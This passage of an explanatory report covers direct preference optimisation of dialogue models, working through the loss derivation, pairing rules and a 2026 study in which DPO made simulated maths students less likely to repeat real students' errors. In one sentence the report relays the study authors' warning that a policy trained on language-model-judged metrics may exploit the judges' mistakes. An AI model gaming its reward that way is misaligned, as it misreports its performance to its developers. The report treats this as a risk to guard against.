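# Direct preference optimisation of dialogue models on their own supervised samples: why the reward signal can be too sparse

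## What are supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation?

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and direct preference optimisation (DPO) are two ways of adapting a language model already trained on a large body of text. SFT trains the model to imitate recorded replies. DPO trains it on pairs of replies to the same context, one marked better than the other, so that the better reply becomes more probable relative to the worse one. Developers usually run SFT first, to get a model that replies in roughly the right manner, and then DPO, to encourage properties that the model did not learn by imitation.

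In dialogue work, the replies in those pairs often come from the SFT model itself, which is cheap. But if the SFT model almost never produces a reply with the wanted property, few replies in the pairs will have it, and DPO may fail to make the property more common or even make it rarer. The main example in this report is the simulated student, a language model trained or prompted to reply as a real student would in a tutoring dialogue.

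### Dialogue models and the supervised loss

A language model reads a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The probability of a whole reply $y$ in a context $x$ is the product of its token probabilities, which Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, write as

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_{t}\pi(y_t\mid y_{<t},x).$$

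The symbol $\pi$ stands for the policy, a reinforcement learning term that here means the model seen as a probability distribution over replies. The model generates a reply by sampling from this distribution, so it can give different replies to the same context.

In a dialogue the context is everything that came before. Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, treat a tutoring dialogue as alternating student turns $s_i$ and tutor turns $t_i$. Their simulated student is a distribution over the next student turn, given the earlier student turns, the tutor's turns up to the latest one, the maths question $q$ under discussion and a prompt $P$ with instructions. SFT adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to minimise

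$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}=-\sum_{n}\sum_{i}\log \pi_\theta\!\left(s_i^n\mid s_{<i}^n,\,t_{\le i}^n,\,q^n,\,P^n\right),$$

where $n$ runs over the dialogues and $i$ over the student turns in each. Suppose a recorded turn has three tokens, to which the model gives probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The turn then has probability 0.02 and contributes $-\ln 0.02 = 3.91$ to the loss. If training doubles that probability to 0.04, the contribution drops to 3.22. As Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, explain, an implementation can process the whole conversation in one pass and set the loss on the other party's turns to zero. The tutor's words then serve as context only, and the model does not learn to produce them.

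Only the recorded turn appears in this loss. Other replies lose probability only because probabilities must sum to one, and the loss treats a reply close to the recorded one the same as nonsense. The loss is also a sum over tokens. If a student wrote "i think its 14" and 14 is a mistake, the mistake is in the last token or two, and the remaining terms reward the model for sounding like a student. Lambert (2025) similarly explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that instruction fine-tuning updates the model token by token, whereas preference training works on whole responses and also shows the model which kinds of response to avoid.

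### From a reward to a loss over pairs

A reward is a number $r(x,y)$ that scores a reply $y$ in a context $x$. Before DPO, the standard way to train on preferences was reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compared pairs of replies, developers fitted a separate reward model to those comparisons, and a reinforcement learning algorithm then raised the expected reward of the policy. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, kept the goal of this procedure and found a way to reach it without the separate reward model or the reinforcement learning loop. The goal is

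$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big].$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy that is usually the SFT model. The second term penalises the policy for diverging from it. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over replies drawn from the policy. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. The positive number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for including it: a learned reward model is accurate only near the replies it was fitted on, and an unpenalised policy can collapse onto a single high-scoring reply.

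The derivation has four steps. First comes the policy that solves the problem exactly. Since both terms are averages over replies from the policy, they fit under one expectation, and dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximisation into

$$\min_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}-\frac{1}{\beta}\,r(x,y)\right].$$

Now let $Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$, and define

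$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)}{Z(x)}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x).$$

Dividing by $Z(x)$ makes $\pi^*$ a proper distribution. For each context, we then minimise the KL divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$, minus $\log Z(x)$, which does not depend on $\pi$. The KL divergence reaches its minimum, zero, when the two distributions are identical, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum.

The best policy is the reference model reweighted by reward. If a context has only two possible replies, with reference probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8 and rewards of 1 and 0, then with $\beta=1$ the first reply is weighted by a factor of $e\approx 2.72$, $Z$ is 1.344, and the optimal probabilities are 0.405 and 0.595. With $\beta=0.1$ the factor is $e^{10}$, about 22,000, and the first reply's probability rises to 99.98 per cent. But the result also depends on the reply's probability under the reference model. With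 the same $\beta=0.1$, a reply that starts at one in a billion and has a reward of 1, when every other reply has a reward of 0, would end at only about one in 45,000.

The second step turns the formula round and solves it for the reward:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log Z(x)+\beta\log\big(\pi^*(y\mid x)\,/\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big).$$

Any policy therefore defines its own reward, $\hat r_\theta(x,y)=\beta\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$, which Rafailov and colleagues call the implicit reward. It omits the $Z$ term because computing $Z$ would mean summing over every possible reply. This is harmless as long as only differences between replies matter. In the two-reply example with $\beta=1$, the implicit rewards are $\ln(0.405/0.2)=0.705$ and $\ln(0.595/0.8)=-0.295$. Neither equals the true reward, but they differ by exactly 1, as the true rewards do.

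The third step supplies a model of preference in which only differences matter. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, sets the probability that one reply beats another to

$$P(y_c\succ y_r\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $y_c$ is the chosen reply and $y_r$ the rejected one. Equal rewards give a probability of one half, and a lead of 1 gives 0.73. Both replies answer the same context, so $\beta\log Z(x)$ cancels when the implicit reward goes in.

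The last step is ordinary maximum likelihood: make the recorded preferences as probable as possible. That gives the DPO loss, averaged over a set $\mathcal{D}$ of pairs and written here with the implicit rewards:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_c)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_r)\big)\Big].$$

The original objective averages over replies from the policy being trained, while the DPO loss averages over the pairs in $\mathcal{D}$. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, point out that DPO has no theoretical guarantee on how much lowering its loss raises the expected reward.

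### What one training step does

Training moves the parameters against the gradient of the loss, which is

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_r)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_c)\big)\,\nabla_\theta\big(\log\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)-\log\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

The final bracket sets the direction of the update. Its first half raises the probability of the chosen reply, in the same way SFT would if that reply were the recorded one, and its second half lowers the probability of the rejected reply. The factor $\sigma(\cdot)$ is a weight between 0 and 1. It is close to 1 when the implicit reward ranks the pair wrongly by a wide margin and shrinks towards 0 as the ranking becomes correct by a wide margin, so the pairs that the model still gets wrong count for more. Rafailov and colleagues report that a version without this weight can make the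 model degenerate. The leading $\beta$ scales the whole update.

The DPO gradient does not include information about how much better the chosen reply was, or in what way. Lambert notes that DPO weights every preference pair equally. A pair of replies that differ slightly in wording starts with the same weight as a pair in which only one reply contains the student's actual mistake.

At the first step, the policy is identical to the reference model, so both log ratios are zero. Since $\sigma(0)$ is one half, the loss is $\ln 2\approx 0.693$ for every pair and every value of $\beta$. To follow one pair through training, suppose a tutor asked for $-3-5$ and the real student answered 2. The chosen reply repeats that mistake, and the rejected reply gives the correct answer, $-8$. The example below uses invented probabilities and $\beta=0.1$.

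| State of the policy | Chosen reply | Rejected reply | Implicit reward margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start, equal to the reference model | 0.020 | 0.100 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Chosen rises, rejected falls | 0.030 | 0.080 | 0.063 | 0.662 |
| Both fall, rejected falls further | 0.015 | 0.050 | 0.041 | 0.673 |

When the chosen reply rises to 0.030 and the rejected one falls to 0.080, the log ratios are $\ln 1.5=0.405$ and $\ln 0.8=-0.223$. Their difference times $\beta$ is 0.063, so the loss is $-\ln\sigma(0.063)=0.662$. The correct answer, which is the rejected reply, is still more than twice as probable as the student's mistake, which is the chosen one. The loss measures movement relative to the reference model, so it can fall for a long time before the chosen reply becomes more likely than the rejected one.

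The loss can also fall while the chosen reply becomes rarer. If the pair's probabilities drop to 0.015 and 0.050, the margin still grows, and 5.5 percentage points of probability go to replies outside the pair. Lambert calls this preference displacement and describes it as a core issue with DPO. It is less clear which replies gain the probability, but one suggestion in the literature is that it goes to behaviour the training data never addressed.

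The smaller $\beta$ is, the more weakly the loss ties the policy to the reference model. For the loss to treat a pair as reasonably settled, say with a modelled preference of 75 per cent, the implicit reward margin must reach $\ln 3$. With $\beta=1$, the ratio of chosen to rejected probability has to triple relative to the reference model. With $\beta=0.1$, it has to grow by a factor of $3^{10}$, or 59,049. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation. *Who Am I?* (2026), a study of student simulation in tutoring dialogues, also used 0.1.

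### Sparse rewards, and offline and online training

The reward behind a preference pair can come from automatic scores instead of human judgments. In the work on simulated students, these scores compare a generated reply with the real student's turn on several criteria. Some criteria are graded, such as similarity in meaning, and almost any two replies differ on them. Others are binary. For example, when the real student made an error, Scarlatos and colleagues give a reply 1 if it makes the same error and 0 if it does not.

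A reward is sparse when it is zero for nearly all sampled replies, as happens with an all-or-nothing criterion that the model seldom meets. Two replies that both score zero cannot be ranked on that criterion, so few comparisons carry any information about it. Xiao and Zhu use the term in an older, different sense, calling human feedback sparse because it arrives only at the end of a reply and not after each token. A reward that is sparse in their sense can still separate almost every pair of replies, and they argue that such end-of-reply rewards work well in practice partly because they are informative. With simulated students, the difficulty is that successes are rare, regardless of when the score arrives.

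How often replies succeed depends partly on which model generates them, and when. In offline training, developers sample and score all the replies once, before training begins. In online training, the replies come from the current model as it changes. Lanchantin and colleagues place both on one scale, $s$, the number of parameter updates between refreshes of the model that generates the replies. Offline DPO has $s=\infty$, fully online DPO has $s=1$, and their semi-online runs use values such as 10 or 100. All three use the same loss over pairs. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) notes that much of the preference training called online collects its data in batches after each model update and is, strictly, only partly online.

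DPO began as an offline method. The abstract of the 2023 paper that introduced it lists "eliminating the need for sampling from the LM during fine-tuning" among its benefits, along with stability and low computational requirements. Scarlatos and colleagues also chose offline training to save computation. According to Xiao and Zhu, the drawback is that the policy cannot explore, because it learns from a fixed dataset and cannot discover strategies outside it.

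The original experiments were unlikely to reveal that drawback. Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on writing positive film reviews, summarising forum posts and single-turn dialogue (one human query and one reply), with models of up to 6 billion parameters. The dialogue training pairs came from a public set of 170,000 conversations, in which an unknown large model had written both replies and people had marked the more helpful one. With GPT-4 as judge, DPO did about as well as sampling 128 replies and keeping the best, while using a fraction of the computation. These results are good evidence that DPO works for helpfulness, which comes in degrees and so lets a judge rank nearly any two replies, but they provide little evidence that it can teach a model to reproduce one particular student's mistake in the middle of a conversation.

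Developers have since used the method widely, including for Llama 3 Instruct and Tülu 3, and research has moved beyond the 2023 results. In the September 2026 version of his textbook, Lambert judges that DPO and related methods perform slightly worse than reinforcement learning in controlled comparisons, but are still widely used because they are simple and because data often matters more than the choice of algorithm.

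The term "on-policy" is ambiguous. In reinforcement learning, it describes data from the exact current state of the model. In preference training, people often apply it to replies from the checkpoint at which training started. Replies sampled once from the SFT model are on-policy in this looser sense, and they match the policy exactly at the first update. The training is still offline because the replies stay fixed as the policy changes.

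## How are preference pairs made from the supervised model's own replies?

The original DPO paper already contained the basic recipe. Rafailov and colleagues outlined a pipeline in which the developer samples two replies per prompt from the reference model and people mark the better one, although in practice they preferred to reuse public datasets. Many developers now sample more than two replies and let a program do the marking. For a dialogue model, the procedure runs as follows:

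1. Take one turn of a recorded dialogue, with everything before it as the context, and sample $n$ candidates for that turn from the SFT model.
2. Score each candidate.
3. Pair up candidates for the same turn, with the higher-scoring one as the chosen reply.
4. Drop the pairs whose scores are too close.
5. Run DPO on the remaining pairs, with the SFT model as both starting point and reference model.

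This is offline training, so the first four steps happen only once.

### Why developers use the model's own replies

The main reason for using the model's own replies is cost. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) points out that extra replies are relatively cheap to generate, while human preference labels are expensive. An automatic scorer removes the need for human labels too. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes using another language model as the judge to build 154,561 pairs for the 8-billion-parameter model in LLM-jp-4, a family of open Japanese and English models.

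Sampling beforehand also takes less computing power than sampling during training. In *RS-DPO*, Khaki, Li and colleagues (2024) compared their offline method with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an online reinforcement learning algorithm. PPO keeps the SFT model, the policy and the reward model in memory together and generates new replies throughout the run. Even with eight 40-gigabyte GPUs, they had to compress the policy and the reward model to 8-bit precision to fit a 7-billion-parameter model. They say their own method needs one or two moderate GPUs. *OffSeeker* (2026), a study of agents that carry out long research tasks, chose DPO on samples from its SFT model for the same reason and produced about 21,000 pairs.

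The other argument is that the SFT model can produce these replies. *From SFT to RL* (2026), a paper on training models to find security flaws in code, describes sampling from the SFT model as typical because it minimises distribution shift, the mismatch between the replies in the training data and those the policy produces. A simulated student that writes three-word answers probably gains little from learning to avoid a polished paragraph it would never write.

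Khaki and colleagues offer some evidence for this. They trained one model on pairs of its own replies and another on the same number of pairs from an existing preference dataset. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which GPT-4 judges how often a model's replies beat those of an older model, the model trained on its own replies won 72.5 per cent of comparisons and the other won 65.3 per cent. They attribute the gap to the source of the replies. But the two sets of pairs also had different judges, and the first had a sharper contrast because each pair held the best and the worst of 16 replies. The source may therefore explain only part of the gap.

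Developers can also mix sources. In *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues (2025) trained a tutor model using candidate replies from human tutors, GPT-4o and two smaller Llama models. GPT-4o supplied most of the good examples, and the smallest model supplied many of the bad ones. This works well when a stronger model already does what the developer wants, but it is much less clear where to get ready-made examples of one student's particular mistake.

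### Seven scores for a simulated student

In their 2026 work on simulated students, Scarlatos and colleagues sampled all candidate replies from the SFT model and scored each one against the recorded turn on seven metrics, all between 0 and 1.

| Metric | Score of a candidate |
|---|---|
| Acts | 1 if it performs the same dialogue act as the recorded turn (answering a maths question, seeking information, not understanding, acknowledging or going off topic), otherwise 0 |
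| Correctness | 1 if it is right where the real student was right, or wrong where the student was wrong, otherwise 0; applies only where the tutor set a task |
| Errors | 1 if it makes the same error as the real student, otherwise 0; applies only where the real student was wrong |
| Knowledge | How closely the change it implies in the student's estimated mastery of each skill matches the change implied by the recorded turn |
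| Cosine similarity | How close it is in meaning to the recorded turn, according to a model that turns texts into vectors |
| ROUGE-L | How many words it shares with the recorded turn, in the same order |
| Tutor response | The average probability per token (a geometric mean) that a tutor model gives to the real tutor's next turn when the candidate comes before it |

GPT-5 mini judges Errors using the dialogue, the recorded turn and the candidate. It is instructed to count two turns as the same error only if they are mathematically equivalent, so a candidate with the correct answer or a different wrong answer scores 0. The metric does not apply to turns where the real student was right or the tutor set no task.

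One of the paper's examples shows how closely a simulated reply must match the student's to score on Errors. A student had to find the missing number in $5/8 \times\,? = 1/6$ and suggested "5/8 divided by 1/6?", which has the division the wrong way round. A simulated reply with the same division scored 1 on Errors. Another, "5/8", was also wrong but scored 0. Both scored 1 on Correctness.

The reward is the plain average of the seven metrics, so each has a weight of one seventh, or 0.143, but some metrics move the average more than others. On the fractions turn, the paper lists nine simulated replies from different methods, and their tutor response scores run only from 0.153 to 0.189. That spread can move the average by about 0.005, while a success on Errors moves it by 0.143. When the SFT model does repeat the student's error, the candidate must also be wrong, so it earns the Correctness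 point too and starts 0.286 ahead of a candidate with the right answer.

Scarlatos and colleagues warn that, because language models do much of the scoring in their metrics, a policy trained on those scores may learn to exploit the models' mistakes (reward hacking). They recommend expert human evaluation whenever the same metrics are used for both training and testing.

### The settings

The data came from Eedi, an online maths platform whose tutors chat with British middle school students about multiple-choice questions. The training set held 1,147 dialogues. Scarlatos and colleagues first ran SFT for three epochs (passes through the data) on two Llama models, one with 8 billion parameters and one with 3 billion. For DPO they used these settings:

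| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Candidates per turn, $n$ | 4 |
| Minimum score gap, $\epsilon$ | 0.1 |
| DPO penalty strength, $\beta$ | 0.1 |
| Turns skipped at the start of each dialogue | 5 |
| Share of training dialogues | 20%, chosen at random |
| Epochs | 1 |
| Pairs, 8B model | 4,998 |
| Pairs, 3B model | 4,703 |

The preference pairs exclude the opening turns because students are hard to predict early in a dialogue, which makes the scores noisy. To save money, the pairs were made from a fifth of the dialogues, and using the full set gave similar performance.

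The gap of 0.1 is a compromise that Scarlatos and colleagues also used in the earlier tutor work, to exclude noisy pairs while keeping enough data to train on. They described $\beta=0.1$ as low compared with the common value of 0.5, which the LLM-jp-4 developers used. The tutor model's scores on student outcomes improved only when the lower $\beta$ let it move further from its reference model.

At 64 pairs per update, 4,998 pairs give about 78 updates, which is a small amount of training. By a rough estimate, the gap filter removed about half of the possible pairs. A fifth of the dialogues is about 229, and the average dialogue has some 23 turns, about half of them the student's. After the skipped turns, perhaps 1,500 to 2,100 student turns remain. Each has four candidates, which make six possible pairs, so there were perhaps 9,000 to 12,500 pairs before filtering. The published totals do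 not divide the surviving pairs by metric, so it is unclear how many contained a success on Errors.

### One turn, worked through

In the earlier example, the tutor asked for $-3-5$ and the student answered 2. We assume the student's exact words were "i think 2". The SFT model produces four candidates. The scores below are invented, except the ROUGE-L scores, which are calculated from the words.

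| Candidate | Acts | Correctness | Errors | Knowledge | Cosine | ROUGE-L | Tutor | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "8" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.543 |
| "i think -8" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.18 | 0.493 |
| "-8" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.369 |
| "idk" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.353 |

The "idk" candidate earns its Correctness point because the judge's instructions count not knowing as incorrect. Of the six possible pairs, two fall below the gap of 0.1: "8" against "i think -8" (0.050) and "-8" against "idk" (0.016). Four remain:

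| Chosen | Rejected | Score gap | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "8" | "idk" | 0.190 | An attempt at an answer, against none |
| "8" | "-8" | 0.174 | A wrong answer, against the right one |
| "i think -8" | "idk" | 0.140 | An attempt at an answer, against none |
| "i think -8" | "-8" | 0.124 | Wording |

Every candidate scores 0 on Errors, so the metric contributes nothing to any of the six gaps. The turn still adds four pairs to the training set, but none of them contains the real student's answer, 2. The second pair favours a wrong answer over the right one, but that wrong answer is 8. In the last two pairs, the chosen reply is the correct answer, although the real student was wrong.

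If the third candidate had been "2" instead of "-8", its average would be 0.779, with Knowledge at 0.95, cosine similarity at 0.80, ROUGE-L at 0.50 and tutor response at 0.20. It would lead the other three by 0.236, 0.286 and 0.426, so it would be the chosen reply in three pairs. Two of the old pairs would also remain. One successful candidate out of four is therefore enough to make the student's mistake the chosen reply in three of this turn's five pairs.

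### Other pairing rules

RS-DPO takes its name from rejection sampling, the practice of generating many replies and discarding those that fail a test. It also considers every pair. Khaki and colleagues sampled 16 replies per prompt from a 7-billion-parameter SFT model, scored them with a reward model, and kept a pair with rewards $r_i$ and $r_j$ when

$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{r_i-r_j}{\tau}\right)>\eta.$$

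Here $\tau$ sets the scale and $\eta$ is the threshold, for which they tried 0.80, 0.85 and 0.90. Because $\sigma$ always rises with its input, the condition is equivalent to

$$r_i-r_j>\tau\ln\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}.$$

So this is the fixed-gap rule of Scarlatos and colleagues in different notation. But the settings $\tau=1$ and $\eta=0.85$ cannot be reused when rewards run from 0 to 1, because they require the chosen reply's reward to exceed the rejected reply's by 1.73.

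Sixteen replies make 120 possible pairs per prompt, or about 1.24 million across the 10,300 prompts in one of their datasets. At a threshold of 0.85, they kept 32,640 of these, under 3 per cent. The number kept depends heavily on how widely the reward model spreads its scores. On a second dataset, the same threshold kept 33,755 pairs with a reward model trained on broad data, but only 11,458 with a weaker one whose scores bunched around the mean.

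The most common alternative is to keep one pair per prompt, made of the best and worst replies. The LLM-jp-4 developers sampled four replies, had the judge score them for helpfulness from 1 to 10, and paired the highest with the lowest. They kept the pair only if the scores differed by at least 2 and the better reply scored above 6. They also dropped pairs if one reply was more than 1.5 times as long as the other, to keep the model from learning to favour a certain length.

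On the first version of the worked turn, pairing only the best reply with the worst keeps "8" over "idk", and on the second it keeps "2" over "idk". The second pair contains the student's mistake but leaves out the more useful contrast between the mistake and the correct answer, which the all-pairs rule includes. A minimum score for the chosen reply, as in LLM-jp-4, would change the first version more. A minimum of 0.6 would remove all four pairs, because the best candidate averaged only 0.543. This would prevent training on a turn with no good reply, but it would still provide no information about the error.

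Khaki and colleagues found that RS-DPO did better than pairing the best reply with the worst, but the evidence is modest. With a threshold of 0.85 on the first dataset, the AlpacaEval win rates were 74.2 and 72.5 per cent respectively, each with a standard error of about 2.5 points. Lowering the threshold to 0.80 raised RS-DPO's win rate to 79.7 per cent, with six times as many pairs as the best-against-worst method. On the second dataset, the same change lowered its win rate from 74.9 to 67.6 per cent when they used the stronger reward model. The settings $\eta=0.80,\ \tau=1$ and $\eta=0.85,\ \tau=0.8$ happen to both require a lead of about 1.39, and they produced almost the same number of pairs. Their win rates still differed, at 79.7 and 77.3 per cent, so differences of two points mean little here.

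All these rules choose among existing candidates, and none could have found a 2 on the first version of the turn. A larger $n$ would make a 2 more likely to appear, but it can also worsen results when the best reply is paired with the worst. When Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) raised the number of samples per prompt from 5 to 200 in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, results on a later version of AlpacaEval fluctuated or declined, mainly because of the rejected reply. Performance was best when they rejected a reply about two standard deviations below the mean reward instead of the worst one. They also got good results with an approximation that rejects the worst of five random samples and chooses the best of all $n$. However, their reward model gave graded scores, so the experiments do not show how much a larger $n$ helps with an all-or-nothing criterion.

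Some developers skip the search for a good candidate. *Who Am I?*, for example, uses the recorded turn as the chosen reply.

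## What happened when simulated students were trained this way?

DPO made the simulated students slightly more realistic on most metrics but less likely to repeat a real student's error. Scarlatos and colleagues released the study in January 2026 and presented it at the Association for Computational Linguistics' annual meeting in July. They had 1,911 tutoring dialogues from Eedi and kept 382 for testing.

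At each student turn in a test dialogue, the model saw the real conversation so far and wrote one reply. The next turn again used the real conversation, so a bad reply could not affect later ones. The scores therefore measure single turns and do not show how well a simulated student would perform over a whole dialogue.

| Metric | SFT 3B | DPO 3B | Change | SFT 8B | DPO 8B | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
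| Acts | 0.6645 | 0.6762 | +0.0117 | 0.6671 | 0.6840 | +0.0169 |
| Correctness | 0.5557 | 0.5748 | +0.0191 | 0.5670 | 0.5761 | +0.0091 |
| Errors | 0.0815 | 0.0584 | −0.0231 | 0.0661 | 0.0529 | −0.0132 |
| Knowledge | 0.8726 | 0.8745 | +0.0019 | 0.8766 | 0.8787 | +0.0021 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.7331 | 0.7345 | +0.0014 | 0.7383 | 0.7390 | +0.0007 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.3058 | 0.3109 | +0.0051 | 0.3212 | 0.3212 | 0 |
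| Tutor response | 0.2033 | 0.2037 | +0.0004 | 0.2038 | 0.2039 | +0.0001 |

Most of the improvement came from Acts and Correctness, and the other gains were tiny. DPO raised the average score across the seven rows by only about 0.002 for both the 3B and 8B models. Errors was the only metric that fell, and it fell for both models. It was also the only metric on which the 8B model did worse than the 3B model.

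The 8B DPO model wrote 2.28 words per turn on average, compared with 4.11 for real students. It rarely made typos or asked for information. Scarlatos and colleagues also found that the fine-tuned models answered correctly more often than real students did and varied their replies little from one student to another.

### How the prompted models did

For comparison, Scarlatos and colleagues prompted two larger OpenAI models from 2025, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 mini, without training them.

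| Method | Model | What the prompt added | Acts | Correctness | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | GPT-4.1 | Only instructions to act like a student | 0.4998 | 0.5926 | 0.0220 |
| OCEAN persona | GPT-4.1 | Ratings of the student on five personality traits | 0.5268 | 0.6039 | 0.0308 |
| In-context learning | GPT-4.1 | A similar dialogue from the training set | 0.5085 | 0.5991 | 0.0319 |
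| Reasoning | GPT-5 mini | The scoring criteria, with time to reason about them | 0.5755 | 0.5870 | 0.0088 |
| Oracle | GPT-4.1 | A summary of the student's behaviour in the same dialogue | 0.5097 | 0.6755 | 0.1872 |

The prompted models scored higher than the fine-tuned ones on Correctness. Scarlatos and colleagues attribute this to the prompted models mostly answering correctly, as real students did on most of the turns the metric covers. A model that answers correctly more often will tend to score higher on Correctness and lower on Errors. DPO changed both scores in the same directions, so a shift towards correct answers may partly explain its results too.

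The reasoning model had the lowest Errors score of all, even though its prompt listed repeating the student's error among the criteria. On the fractions question, where the real student set up the division the wrong way round, it wrote a complete and correct solution. However, it beat the other prompted models on Acts and Knowledge, so the reasoning seems to have helped with some aspects of student behaviour.

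The oracle's score of 0.1872 is more than twice that of any other method, but it depends on leaked information. GPT-4.1 first read the whole dialogue, including the turns to be predicted, and summarised the student's behaviour and types of error. In one dialogue, the tutor asked which of −5, −8, 7 and −6 was the biggest, and the student chose −5. The summary included that mistake. Even with this help, GPT-4.1 repeated the student's error less than a fifth of the time. The summary does not identify the turn at which an error occurs, which may explain some of the failures. The persona and in-context prompts also drew on the full dialogue, but less directly, and they gained little on Errors.

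### The proposed explanation

Scarlatos and colleagues suggest that the fall in Errors is "possibly due to a sparse reward signal". All the candidates came from the SFT model, which rarely repeats a student's error, so the pairs may have contained too few successes for DPO to learn from. They name reasoning, online reinforcement learning and data augmentation (enlarging the training set with new or altered examples) as possible remedies, but did not train a model with any of them.

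They explain differently why the gains are small overall, saying that what a student will do next is inherently hard to predict. That difficulty could also affect Errors.

A lack of successes would explain why the score failed to rise, but not, by itself, why it fell. If the fall is real, something else in the pairs must have pushed the policy away from the students' errors. This can happen when the chosen reply is preferred for its wording but gives the correct answer.

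### How many errors did the models match?

The published rates are easier to judge as counts, but the study does not publish counts, so the ones here are inferred from the decimals. The smallest number of turns that reproduces all nine Errors scores to four decimal places is 908, so the test set probably had 908 turns on which the real student was wrong. A match is a reply that the judge, GPT-5 mini, accepted as the same error as the real student's.

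| Method | Errors score | Matches out of 908 | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT 3B | 0.0815 | 74 | 0.009 |
| DPO 3B | 0.0584 | 53 | 0.008 |
| SFT 8B | 0.0661 | 60 | 0.008 |
| DPO 8B | 0.0529 | 48 | 0.007 |
| Zero-shot | 0.0220 | 20 | 0.005 |
| OCEAN persona | 0.0308 | 28 | 0.006 |
| In-context learning | 0.0319 | 29 | 0.006 |
| Reasoning | 0.0088 | 8 | 0.003 |
| Oracle | 0.1872 | 170 | 0.013 |

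DPO therefore cost the 3B model 21 matches and the 8B model 12. The standard error estimates how much a score would typically vary if the researchers had drawn a different set of turns. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula for a yes-or-no score with observed rate $m$ on $n$ items, and the formula for the difference between two models:

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{m(1-m)}{n}},\qquad \text{SE}_{A-B}=\sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2+\text{SE}_B^2}.$$

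For the 3B models, the difference is 0.0231 with a standard error of 0.0120, or 1.9 standard errors. For the 8B models, it is 0.0132 with a standard error of 0.0111, or 1.2 standard errors. The usual threshold is about two standard errors, so the 3B result is borderline and the 8B result could easily be chance.

This calculation treats the two models as if they had answered different questions. Both answered the same 908 turns, and Miller recommends using the differences turn by turn, which usually gives a smaller standard error. Suppose SFT alone matched the student on $b$ turns and DPO alone on $c$ turns. Turns where both succeeded or both failed cancel out, and the difference is approximately

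$$\frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}$$

standard errors from zero. The study does not give $b$ and $c$, but the totals limit them. At 3B, $b-c$ is 21. If the two models had no matches in common, $b+c$ would be 127 and the result 1.9. With just ten matches in common, $b+c$ drops to 107 and the result passes 2.0. With 40 in common, it is 3.1. The DPO model started as a copy of the SFT model and had only one short round of training, so an overlap well above ten seems likely, and the fall at 3B is probably more than an accident of which turns were in the test set.

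The 8B result is less clear. There $b-c$ is 12, which reaches two standard errors only if the SFT model shares at least 36 of DPO's 48 matches. On the fractions question, the DPO model repeated the student's division and the SFT model did not, so DPO gained at least one match while losing others.

These figures leave out two further sources of uncertainty. The first is that turns from one dialogue are not independent, because a student who is confused at one turn may well be confused at the next. Miller found that allowing for such groups could triple the standard error on a reading benchmark with many questions per passage. Here there were only about 2.4 wrong turns per dialogue, so if they were spread evenly, the standard error would grow by about half at most. That would still be enough to put the 3B result back in doubt if the overlap is small. The second source is variation between training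 runs. The study gives one score per model, and another run with different random pairs might have ended a few matches higher or lower. When *Who Am I?* applied the same DPO method to new dialogues, Errors rose slightly, from 0.102 to 0.108 at 8B and from 0.108 to 0.119 at 3B.

DPO probably brought no substantial improvement. Even on the less favourable unpaired calculation, the 95 per cent interval for the 8B change runs from −0.035 to +0.009, so a gain of more than about eight matches in 908 is unlikely. The gains on other metrics are also uncertain. The decimals suggest roughly 4,000 scored turns for Acts and 2,300 for Correctness. With those counts, the four increases on these metrics are between 0.6 and 1.6 unpaired standard errors.

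By contrast, chance cannot plausibly explain the gap between the oracle and everything else, or between the SFT models and zero-shot prompting.

### Training on one reward at a time

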